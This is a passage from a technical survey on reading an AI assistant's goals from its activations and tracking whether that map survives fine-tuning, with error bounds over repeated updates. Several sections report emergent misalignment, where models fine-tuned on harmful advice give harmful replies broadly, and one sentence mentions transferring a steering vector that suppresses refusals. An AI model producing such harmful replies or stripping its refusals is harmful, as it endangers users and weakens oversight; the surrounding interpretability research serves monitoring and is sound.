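- Removing the direction from Gemma left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it.
- The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference.

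*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the last problem too. It took a single direction from a model's value judgments, and Gilg and colleagues report that this direction also controls the model's answers about sentiment and truth. One direction for "good" wouldn't be enough for the assistant that must choose between honesty and flattery, because its goal model needs separate weights on Truth and Approval.

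Gilg and colleagues also ran an interchange intervention, in which they showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original prompt. If these activations encode which slot the model chose, the model should switch to the other task, and it did in 57% of cases. In a smaller test, the switch rate fell from 84% to 31% when the receiving prompt contained unrelated tasks, so the activations encode more than "pick the second option". The intervention locates part of the Choice variable, which comes after the values have been compared.

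In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use "value" differently, to mean the chance that a model's answer will be correct. They found that under 1% of the neurons in a layer are enough to predict this chance. Setting these "value neurons" to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons barely changed its accuracy.

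Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may simply have unusually large activations. Even if the neurons do track success, a model can estimate its chance of being right without ranking correct answers above pleasing ones.

### What a goal model can be mapped to so far

The table sorts these findings by the part of a goal model they could supply. It includes traits such as sycophancy, for which researchers have found directions called persona vectors. A later section covers these vectors.

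| Part of a goal model | Readable from activations | Changes behaviour when edited |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes, in the maze network | Yes, but less than moving the cheese does |
| Plan | Yes, in Sokoban networks | Yes, including whole routes |
| Trait | Yes, in language models | Yes |
| Overall value of an option | Yes, in Gemma and Qwen | Strongly in Gemma, barely in Qwen |
| Complete ordering over outcomes | Partly, through probes for fitted utilities | Not shown |

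None of these studies shows that a complete goal model predicts the results of swaps. To test an ordering of outcomes, researchers could copy the activations that hold one outcome's value into the network's run on a prompt about another outcome. The fitted utilities would then have to predict the network's new choices between that second outcome and many different alternatives.

The table does not include a variable for the preference ordering, which is what preference upgrades act on. A developer could use the table's variables to check whether training changed a target, a plan or a trait, but would still have to infer the ordering from the assistant's choices.

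## Whether a map survives further training

A developer who has located a target or a trait in a network can use that map to check what further training changed, but only if the map still works on the new weights.

### Which changes of representation preserve an abstraction

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study the case where the computation stays the same and only the internal coordinates change. They start with a network whose activations a researcher has already divided into *blocks* of one or more numbers, with one block for each concept in the high-level model.

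Take the assistant that computes Value = 2S − z from the total gain S and the harm z, and suppose that one of its layers stores exactly these two numbers. Each number is a block. The table shows three ways in which the layer could change while the assistant's output stays the same:

| First number | Second number | Output | Does each concept still have its own block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3S | z | ⅔ × first − second | Yes |
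| z | S | 2 × second − first | Yes, but the blocks have changed places |
| S + z | z | 2 × first − 3 × second | No |

In the last row, reading S requires both numbers. To set S to 0, an experimenter would have to set the first number to the current value of z, which varies by input.

According to the theorem, a change preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if it consists of an invertible change inside each block (one that loses no information), followed by a permutation of the individual coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction. The permutation can move a block's coordinates in among those of other blocks, as long as the researcher keeps track of them.

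This guarantee holds only if the researcher updates the map too. The new map first undoes the permutation, then undoes the change inside the block, and then applies the old reading. With the old map, a researcher would read a gain of 2 as 6 in the first row of the table and mistake harm for gain in the second. The theorem guarantees that a correct new map exists, with a separate block for each concept, but not that the old map will keep working.

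Zaghw and colleagues illustrate an unsafe change with two bits, x₁ and x₂, each representing one concept. The new representation stores the XOR of x₁ and x₂, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, followed by x₂. This change loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the second stored bit into the first. The two models still agree if the experimenter can use this copying as an intervention. But the abstraction is no longer constructive, because the first concept depends on both stored bits and the second concept also depends on one of them.

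Zaghw and colleagues prove that mixing blocks always breaks some abstraction by considering the most detailed one, which keeps the complete value of every block. If this abstraction survives the change, one can compute each old block from a single group of new coordinates, so the change can't have mixed the blocks.

A less detailed abstraction can survive some mixing. Suppose there are four bits in two blocks, and the high-level model records only whether the two bits in each block differ. A change that flips both bits of the first block whenever x₃, a bit in the second block, is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't affect whether the bits within each block differ. A goal model that records little may therefore survive changes that would break a more detailed one, though the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

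Zaghw and colleagues also tested the idea on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They generated the inputs from two pairs of hidden factors, and the high-level model kept one factor from each pair. They trained one reference network and ten others from different random starting weights. They kept only those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, where always guessing the average input gives an error of 1. Four of the ten met this threshold, and the other six had errors of about 0.10.

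To set a concept to a new value, the researchers moved its block in the reference network to the nearest point with that value. They then translated the edited block into each of the four other networks, using a linear map fitted by running the same inputs through both networks. Because they knew how the factors produced the inputs, they could compute the correct result of each edit. Across 10,000 interventions, the error was about 0.007 in the reference network and 0.009 to 0.012 in the others. Reconstruction alone gave errors of 0.007 to 0.008, so translating the edits added little error. But the networks' architecture matched the process that generated the data, and real networks can't be expected to have that match.

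The theorem also assumes that the researcher already has an exact abstraction of a model without randomness, and it covers only interventions on whole blocks. More importantly for the developer, it concerns new descriptions of the same computation. The same high-level model fits before and after such a change, so the only matching preference upgrade is one that changes nothing. Raising the importance of truth from 1 to 2 changes the computation itself, so experiments are needed to find out whether variables stay in place during that kind of training.

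### Old maps that still work

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested an old map directly in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They gave language models lists such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in total, and asked what one box contained. In Llama-7B, they found that 72 attention heads formed a *circuit* for this task, meaning a set of components that can reproduce the behaviour by themselves. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, the model's accuracy stayed the same.

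They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, without adjusting the selection:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the old circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

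The old circuit accounted for 88 to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while equally large random sets of heads had an accuracy of about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit did better than the whole original model.

The heads also kept their roles in all four models. Prakash and colleagues changed one aspect of the prompt at a time and found that the heads pass the box's position in the list to later heads, which use it to look up the object. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved its performance, so the models must store this information in compatible ways.

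The old map was incomplete, however. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which contained most of the original 72. A developer who tested only the old circuit would have missed over a hundred heads that fine-tuning had brought into the task. The models also got better at tracking objects only as a side effect of training on other things. Training meant to change an assistant's priorities, by contrast, targets the mechanism that the map describes, so the map may be less likely to survive.

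In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied training that did change how a model behaves towards users. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. All three then gave harmful replies on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, which a later section covers.

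For each copy, they averaged the difference in activations between harmful and acceptable replies to get a direction. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked, three were among the top five in all three copies. Picking five heads at random for each copy would give all three sets at least one head in common less than once in a thousand tries.

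To test whether the top five heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced their outputs with those of the original model while each fine-tuned copy wrote its replies. The table gives the share of harmful replies, based on 144 replies to nine prompts in each condition, except that the last column averages ten random selections:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
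|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies remained just as coherent. The five heads clearly contributed to the harmful replies, but they weren't the whole cause, especially in the medical model.

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the receiving model favoured harmful replies over acceptable ones. On average, the copied outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads. A map from one fine-tuned model can therefore show where to look in another. But the overlap may be smaller between models that have less in common, because all three models came from the same original and the heads were found using replies written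 by the medical model.

A map can sometimes locate what training will use before training starts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a subspace that existed in the model before it was fine-tuned on harmful data. Adding activity in this subspace to the model before fine-tuning produced broad misalignment. Fine-tuning alone led to misaligned replies in 58 of 83 groups of questions, but in none when the subspace was removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning.

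### Maps that work after a new search

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks the original models did badly, such as arithmetic and finding least common multiples. They argued that earlier studies had mostly used tasks the models could already do, where fine-tuning has less to change. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on each task and searched for a new circuit at every checkpoint, keeping the 5% of connections that mattered most.

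The new circuits reproduced over 80% of the model's performance at every checkpoint on most tasks. The lowest figure was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. Reproducing the model's performance was less of an achievement at the start, when the model performed poorly. But the results show that repeating the search can keep finding circuits while a model learns a task.

The connections in these circuits changed two to three times as much as the components did, and the changes became smaller as training went on. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the finding that fine-tuning only adds components to an existing circuit. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit could still account for most of the model's performance, while Wang and colleagues measured how much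 each new circuit differed from the last. An old circuit can still account for most of the performance even if a new search finds many additional parts, as happened in the models trained on arithmetic.

The search itself may also cause some of the differences between circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples used in a search with others that mean the same thing can produce a substantially different circuit. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by altering between 10% and 90% of their examples and searching again. The circuits changed less in the trained models than in a model with random weights. A developer could go further by running the search on one checkpoint with several sets of equivalent prompts. Differences between checkpoints would be evidence that training changed the circuit only if they were larger than the differences between these repeated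 searches.

The high-level model can stay the same even when components really do change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research on Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training, in which individual components changed but the overall algorithm remained stable. In that case, the developer would refit the map and keep the goal model.

### When no map works

Dalton's search for the carry in addition failed both before and after the later stages of post-training. Dalton also replaced all the activations of one layer at the eight tokens just before the relevant digit, but this never produced the predicted answer in 64 tests.

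Replacing everything at those positions would have transferred a carry stored there in any form, including one that no rotation could isolate. The failure therefore suggests that the model stored the carry elsewhere or didn't use one. But the replacement also transferred other information, which could have caused the failure.

Dalton did find one effect of training in the models' written solutions. Every checkpoint gave more accurate final answers when it read another checkpoint's solution if that solution came from the final checkpoint rather than an earlier one. So training improved the written steps, even though no map explained how the model produced them.

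Further training could leave a variable that no rotation can isolate. Suppose it changed the assistant's layer from (S, z) to (S + z, z), as in the last row of the first table. The assistant would still compute 2S − z, but DAS could no longer isolate S. The only direction that does not depend on z is the difference between the layer's two numbers, and a swap along that direction changes the output by 2.5 for each unit of gain instead of 2. A researcher who allowed only rotations would conclude that the variable had disappeared, but one who allowed any linear change of coordinates could recover it by subtracting the second number from the first.

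### Comparing two networks directly

Instead of fitting each network to a high-level model separately, a developer can test whether parts of one network work in another. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) extends DAS to do this. The method, MAS, learns one rotation for each network so that the same piece of information occupies matching subspaces. Apart from a scaling factor, the swap is

h′ = h_base + R₁ᵀ(R₂·h_source − R₁·h_base)

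This is the DAS formula, except that R₁ belongs to the network that receives the information and R₂ to the one that supplies it.

Further training can move a variable to a new direction without changing what its values represent, as the gains-and-harm network from the section on interchange interventions shows. In the old network, S lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71). After training, the neurons hold √2·S and √2·z, so S lies along (1, 0). If S is 3 on the source input, the new network supplies 4.24. Putting this value into the old network on the base (1, 0, 1) changes its neurons from (2, 0) to (4, 2), and the output becomes 5, as the goal model predicts.

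MAS trains on swaps in both directions, as well as swaps within each network, and its score is the accuracy in the worst direction. This makes it stricter than *model stitching*, which replaces all of one network's activations at some point with a transformed version of another's. Stitching can succeed even if the networks work differently, because it only needs to find one suitable pattern of activations for each output. In one of Grant's tests, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map restricted to two dimensions, while MAS and DAS needed about four. Comparing ten checkpoints in every direction would take 90 maps with stitching but only ten with MAS, though Grant tested MAS only on pairs of networks.

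Grant trained small networks to read a series of symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Standard measures of correlation between activations suggested that a recurrent network and a transformer represented the task somewhat similarly. But swapping activations between them mostly failed, because the recurrent network carries the count from one step to the next while the transformer recomputes it at each step.

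Other recurrent networks were trained to produce the count modulo 4 or rounded to a multiple of 3. DAS found a variable for the count in each of them, but swapping the count between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. Two networks can therefore have the same high-level variable without one map working for both.

In a more realistic test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. Grant found no significant difference for the non-toxic models. These swaps transferred whatever information helped the receiving model continue the other model's text, so they don't show which variable had changed. To test a preference upgrade, a developer could instead swap only Truth between the old and new networks. If the swaps work in both directions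 but the networks rank the same replies differently, the upgrade probably changed how the network uses Truth.

Other methods transfer tools between models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns maps between two models' activations and uses them to transfer probes and steering vectors, including one that suppresses refusals. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) transfer circuits from smaller models to larger ones. Their method learns a matrix that converts importance scores for the small model's components into scores for the large model's components. They train the matrix to select components that can restore the large model's normal output on a corrupted prompt.

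The score measures how much of the large model's performance the selected components recovered, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In a transfer from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, the matrix scored an average of 0.44 on tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.38 for a direct search in the larger model and 0.25 for a random matrix. Scrambling the small model's scores removed most of the advantage, so the matrix wasn't simply selecting components that are useful for every task.

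Transfer worked less well across larger gaps in model size. On multiple-choice questions, the best transfer to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.51, compared with 1.02 for a direct search. For Qwen models, the transfers scored 0.30 to 0.37 and the direct searches 1.07 to 1.13. Checkpoints of one model are more alike than models of different sizes, so Shao and colleagues' method might work better between checkpoints, but they didn't test this. The method also transfers only the importance of components, so it doesn't tell the developer what they represent.

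*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify the algorithm. It treats two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, the researchers make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task. They check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if the resemblance is equal on average and 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more.

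They first tested the score on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks from each. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on working out who receives something, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

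For a developer, a high score after fine-tuning would be evidence that the algorithm had stayed the same. But the method requires an already identified circuit, because researchers must know which components they can safely alter. The method's mathematical bounds also become looser when very different networks can implement the same high-level model, which is likely for a goal model with only a few variables. And if the developer meant to change the assistant's goals, they can't tell from a low score whether training made the intended change or a different one.

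## Error bounds over many updates

No map fits a large network exactly, and a goal model that is slightly wrong after one update may be badly wrong after a hundred. Errors can accumulate in two ways. A developer may *stack* abstractions by simplifying the network into a middle model, such as an algorithm for answering questions, and then simplifying the middle model into a goal model. Or the developer may *repeat* an upgrade, predicting each new goal model from the previous prediction instead of from the network. Most published bounds are for stacking, which involves no training.

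### Stacking abstractions

Whether the error of a stack is at most the sum of the errors of its steps depends on how the errors are measured. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives an example in which this bound fails under the usual measure. Two air conditioners, A₁ and A₂, affect the temperature of a room, and all three variables run from 1 to 100. Temperatures above 1 are fairly common if both air conditioners are set to 100, less common if only A₁ is, and rare otherwise. The first simplification removes the influence of A₂ on the temperature, and the second also removes the influence of A₁.

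Rischel and Weichwald compare what the models predict when both air conditioners are set to 100. The KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, which add up to 0.61, but it is 1.52 between the original model and the final one. They also prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

The same thing can happen with an assistant. Suppose it gives in to 40% of objections, the middle model predicts 10%, and the goal model predicts 0.1%. The KL divergence is 0.31 from the assistant to the middle model and 0.37 from the middle model to the goal model, but 2.09 from the assistant directly to the goal model. KL weights each outcome by how often the more detailed model produces it, so the goal model's underestimate of giving in has a weight of 10% in the second step and 40% in the direct comparison.

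Rischel and Weichwald use the *Jensen–Shannon distance* instead. If a coin toss decides which of two distributions a sample comes from, this distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the sample gives about the toss. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. In the air-conditioner example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22 by this measure, and the error over both steps is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

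They prove that this holds for every stack. The proof replaces one model at a time, first the network with the middle model and then the middle model with the goal model. It relies on two facts about the distance:

- Going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly (the *triangle inequality*).
- Translating two distributions with the same map never moves them further apart.

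Some other distances lack the second property. If a map doubles the gap between two values, an error of 1 in the middle model becomes an error of 2 in the goal model. For such distances, the sum is still a valid bound if we allow only maps that don't increase the distance between values.

A developer who has measured how well the middle model fits the network could therefore compare the goal model with the middle model without further experiments on the network. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas prove the triangle inequality for four kinds of interventional error, including failures of the commuting square for interventions. The sum of the two steps' errors is only an upper limit on the total error, since the errors can cancel.

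They also show that errors can't be added up along a causal chain in the same way. Suppose a passage changes what an assistant believes, and its belief changes its reply. A goal model could predict both effects perfectly and still mispredict the passage's effect on the reply, because the network may also have a direct path from passage to reply. Perfect predictions for Truth and Approval separately also don't guarantee that the model will be right when an experimenter sets both. The developer has to test these combinations.

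A model that predicts almost nothing can also have a low total, like Jenner's abstraction that keeps no information. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) propose adding a penalty for the information an abstraction discards.

These bounds use the worst case over interventions. Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for their Causal Abstraction Error, which averages over random interventions. They measure the distance between two distributions by *total variation*, the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. With KL divergence, the bound needs an extra term and a further condition.

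The average version also requires the interventions at the different levels to be compatible. When interventions in the goal model are translated into the middle model and then into the network, they must produce the same mix of interventions that the developer used to measure each step. In the cholesterol example, the model with only total cholesterol had an average error of 3 when 5% of diets worked through HDL. If half the interventions in a still simpler model above it worked through HDL, the same step would contribute an average error of 30.

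### Repeating updates

For repeated updates, the developer needs a distance d between goal models, such as the largest difference in any goal's importance. Let θₙ be the weights after n training updates. Let mₙ be the goal model the developer predicts by reading m₀ = A(θ₀) off the initial weights and applying U n times, so mₙ₊₁ = U(mₙ). The error eₙ is the distance d(A(θₙ), mₙ).

The bound needs two numbers. The first, ε, is the most by which one training update can miss the matching upgrade:

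d(A(T(θ)), U(A(θ))) ≤ ε

The second, L, is the most by which the upgrade can stretch the distance between two goal models:

d(U(m), U(m′)) ≤ L · d(m, m′)

To get from the true goal model after the next update to the predicted one, we can go through U(A(θₙ)), the result of upgrading the current true goal model. The first part of this detour is at most ε, and the second is at most L times the current error. By the triangle inequality,

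eₙ₊₁ ≤ ε + L · eₙ

Starting from e₀ = 0, the error is at most ε after one update, ε(1 + L) after two, and in general

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

Three upgrades to the importance of truth show what L means. If U adds a fixed amount, two goal models that differ by 0.1 still differ by 0.1 afterwards, so L = 1. If U closes a tenth of the gap to a target, the difference shrinks to 0.09, so L = 0.9. If U raises the importance by 10%, it grows to 0.11, so L = 1.1. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

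| Updates | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.1 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With L = 0.9, the error stays below 0.1 however long training lasts. With L = 1.1, the prediction looks good for ten updates, but after a hundred the error bound is about 1,378, which is too large for the prediction to be accurate in absolute terms. However, an importance that starts at 1 and grows by 10% with each update is about 13,781 after a hundred updates, so an error of 1,378 is only a tenth of it. The developer therefore has to compare the bound with the size of the quantity being predicted.

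Reinforcement learning has the same bound for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for environments with random outcomes and show that it can't be improved for deterministic linear models. Their bound can use the smaller of the model's and the environment's stretch factors, because both act on the same states. Here, training acts on weights while U acts on goal models, so the developer can use only U's stretch factor unless training happens to follow an exact rule at the level of goals.

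The first reading may also be wrong, and ε and L may change during training. Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, prove a general form that covers this. They study a transformer that carries out a known algorithm step by step, but the argument works for any repeated rule. In the present notation, it is

eₙ ≤ e₀ · (L₀ · L₁ · … · Lₙ₋₁) + the sum of every εₜ · (Lₜ₊₁ · … · Lₙ₋₁)

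Each error is multiplied by the stretch factors of all the later steps. After a hundred updates, an initial misreading of 0.05 is still 0.05 if L = 1, could grow to 689 if L = 1.1, and practically disappears if L = 0.9.

Their algorithm also shows that the worst case can happen and be hard to notice. It searches for a causal graph and repeatedly updates a number that sets the penalty for cycles. If the graph has no cycles, nothing corrects an error in this number. An implementation that adds an error of ε at each step is off by exactly nε after n steps, but the graph can still be right. Similarly, a developer who checks only an assistant's choices could miss a growing error in the values behind them until a later update makes it affect those choices.

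### A map that changes between updates

The derivation above uses one map A throughout. If the developer refits the map, the old and new versions may give different goal models for the same weights. Let δ be the largest such difference. The detour then has a third part, and if the developer refits after every update, the bound becomes

eₙ ≤ (ε + δ)(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The developer can measure δ by applying both maps to one checkpoint. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.02 and L = 1, the bound after a hundred updates is 3 with a refit after every update, and 1.2 with a refit after every tenth. But refitting less often gives the map more time to become outdated, which could raise ε.

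This bound is too pessimistic if the refitted maps vary around one correct map. If every reading is within r of the correct one, the first and last readings add at most rLⁿ + r to the bound for the correct map. The readings in between add nothing, because the developer never bases a prediction on them. With L = 1, this is at most 2r, however many times the developer refits. The larger bound is for maps that drift steadily in one direction, so that "honesty" gradually comes to mean something else.

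### Bounds from neighbouring fields

No published bound appears to exist on the error of a causal abstraction over training. *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (2026) bounds approximation errors in a network during training. Its proof goes through the updates one at a time, and the bound at step k includes a factor Cᵏ⁺¹, for a constant C. This resembles the growth when L is above 1, but the paper isn't about high-level models.

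Work on *Markov chains* comes closer to the question about goals. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Lumping* merges its states into groups and treats the groups as the states of a smaller chain. This is exact if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given other group, a condition called *ordinary lumpability*. This condition is a probabilistic version of the requirement that training should keep fibres together. Méloux and colleagues describe a related condition, *dynamic causal consistency*, which requires detailed states that share a high-level label to still share one after the next step.

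Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, bound the error each step adds when lumping is only approximate. Suppose a group contains two states, one with a 10% chance of moving to a second group and the other with a 12% chance, and the chain otherwise stays in the first group. If the smaller chain uses 11%, it is off by at most 0.01 per step from this group. Applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions never increases the total variation between them, so L is at most 1, and the total error is at most the sum of the errors added at each step.

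One could apply this to training, because developers usually choose each batch of examples at random. The weights, together with any running averages kept by the training method, then form a Markov chain, and each fibre is a group. If the upgrade predicts the probabilities of the next goal model to within ε for all weights in every fibre, its prediction after n updates is off by at most nε. This bound has no stretch factor, but probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is uninformative after a hundred updates.

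Control theory has a related notion, *approximate bisimulation*, for errors that stay small forever. It pairs the states of two systems so that paired states look alike to within a tolerance, and whatever step one system takes, the other can take a step that leads to another such pair. For example, when L = 0.9, a goal model within 0.1 of the true one is still within 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 after another update.

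### Average errors and changing inputs

Developers can measure ε only on some weight settings and some prompts, but the bound requires ε to hold at every step of the run. Asadi and colleagues likewise assume that their one-step error holds for every state and action.

If L is at most 1, the average error over the steps of the run is enough to bound the total error, because the total is at most the sum of the individual errors. The bound is 1 whether each of a hundred updates is off by 0.01 or one is off by 1 and the rest are exact. With L = 1.1, an error of 1 at the last of the hundred updates stays 1, but the same error at the first update could grow to about 12,500. The average can therefore greatly understate the effect of a rare error early in training.

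Training also shifts the distribution of inputs away from the one on which the developer measured the error. An assistant that has learned to disagree will have different conversations from one that gives in, and its activations will differ even on the old prompts. If the goal model fails on only one subject and the updated assistant attracts more prompts about that subject, the average error rises even though the goal model fits each prompt as well as before.

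*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It defines an abstraction error that combines results over a range of environments as well as interventions. A developer could take the worst result over several plausible mixes of prompts. The resulting ε would be larger but would remain valid as long as training kept the prompts within that range. The developer would still have to guess the range before training.

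### Near-ties

There may be no finite L if small differences in value can change a ranking. Suppose the assistant always gives the reply with the highest value, and training adds 1 to the value of whichever reply it gives. Take two goal models that assign a true reply and a pleasing one the values (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). The models differ by 0.01 on each reply. After one update they are (2.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 2.00), which differ by 1.01, so the update has multiplied the distance by 101. With values of 1.000 and 0.999, the factor would be 1,001, and it grows without limit as the two values get closer.

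A *margin* between the options prevents this. If every predicted value is within e of the true one, two options whose predicted values differ by more than 2e are in the right order. Both goal models then pick the same reply, training adds 1 to the same value in each, and L is 1 again.

The margin also limits how far ahead the developer can predict a ranking. Suppose ε is 0.01 for each value and the predicted gap between two replies stays at 0.5. The bound guarantees their order for 24 updates if L = 1, and for 13 if L = 1.1. If L = 0.9, the error in each value never reaches 0.1, so the bound guarantees their order for any number of updates.

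But a developer who wants to reverse a ranking can't keep a margin throughout if training moves the values gradually, because the values have to pass through a tie. Suppose truth starts 0.3 below approval and gains 0.05 on it with each update, with L = 1 and the same ε. For the first four updates, approval is certainly ahead. From the fifth to the tenth, the gap is too small for the developer to know which is ahead. From the eleventh on, truth is certainly ahead. The developer can predict that the ranking will reverse but not exactly when. If the training depends on the ranking, as in the example above, even the final result becomes uncertain, because the two possible orders lead to different updates.

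A goal model that predicts probabilities avoids the jump in choices. If the probability of each of two replies is proportional to exp(Value), an error of 0.02 in the gap between their Values changes either probability by at most 0.005, even at a tie. A model that records only a ranking, however, cannot have a nonzero error smaller than one swapped pair, so setting ε to 0.01 swapped pairs would allow no error at all.

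Some changes to a ranking are nevertheless stable. For example, the lexicographic upgrade ⇑truth corrects any earlier mistake in ranking a true reply against a false one and adds no new mistakes. If we measure the distance between two goal models by the number of pairs they order differently, L is at most 1 for this upgrade. The bound is useful only if training behaves like the upgrade.

### Measuring again at checkpoints

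The simplest way to stop errors from growing is to replace the old prediction at a checkpoint with a goal model read off the current weights. The developer then continues from the new reading, and the sum in the bound starts again from zero, apart from the error in that reading.

With ε = 0.01, L = 1.1 and readings accurate to 0.02, measuring every ten updates keeps the error below about 0.21, while predicting all hundred updates from an exact first reading gives an error bound of 1,378. A developer who can tolerate an error of 0.5 can measure every sixteen updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the equivalent practice with world models, where many methods predict only a few steps ahead before returning to real data.

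Each reading also tests the previous prediction. If the reading and the prediction differ by 0.3 after ten updates, but the bound allows only 0.21 plus 0.02 for the new reading, then at least one of ε, L and the accuracy of the readings must be worse than the developer assumed. To measure the disagreement at a checkpoint, the developer could adapt a game that Rischel and Weichwald describe. One player chooses an intervention, and a coin toss decides whether the result comes from the real system or from the model. The other player sees both the intervention and the result, then estimates the probability that the result is real. The more accurately this player can estimate, the larger the model's error.

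A new reading corrects the variables in the goal model but doesn't reveal omitted ones, such as the imbalance between the weights in the two-weight network, so ε can keep growing even if every reading is exact. A series of good readings also doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. Yang and colleagues prove that, in networks that start with very small weights, a feature's direction can look perfectly consistent across contexts for any fixed length of training and still become less consistent later.

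Reading off the goal model more often takes more computation and shortens the time over which the goal model predicts anything. If the developer has to read it off after every update, it can still predict the next update, but the developer can't use it to plan a whole training run.

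## Experiments that compare weight updates with the intended change

A developer needs to know the correct result of a single update to measure how far the update misses its intended effect. People disagree about the correct result for goals, but Bayes' rule is a widely accepted standard for how much new evidence should change each belief. The cleanest comparisons so far therefore concern facts, such as where somebody went to school.

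No experiment described here tested the full condition A(T(θ)) = U(A(θ)). A full test would require a high-level model that passes interchange interventions before training, an upgrade specified in advance, and reading the high-level model from the weights again after training, by the same rules. Researchers have instead compared answers, probes and the effects of steering. Their results can still support one explanation of a mismatch over another.

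### Edits with a known correct result

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built a small world in which they could calculate the correct result of an edit. They took people, places and their properties from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into simple sentences. Some properties depended on others, so that a person's school, for example, made some occupations more likely. They then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on only these sentences, and it memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

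They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences by counting how often each fact appeared. To predict a person's occupation, this model averages over the schools the person might have attended:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

In an invented example, 80% of the people from one school are architects, as are 10% of those from another. If someone has a 90% chance of having attended the first school and a 10% chance of having attended the second, the chance that they are an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. New evidence then makes the second school 95% likely, and the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. The evidence is only about the school, but the correct update also changes the probability that the person is an architect.

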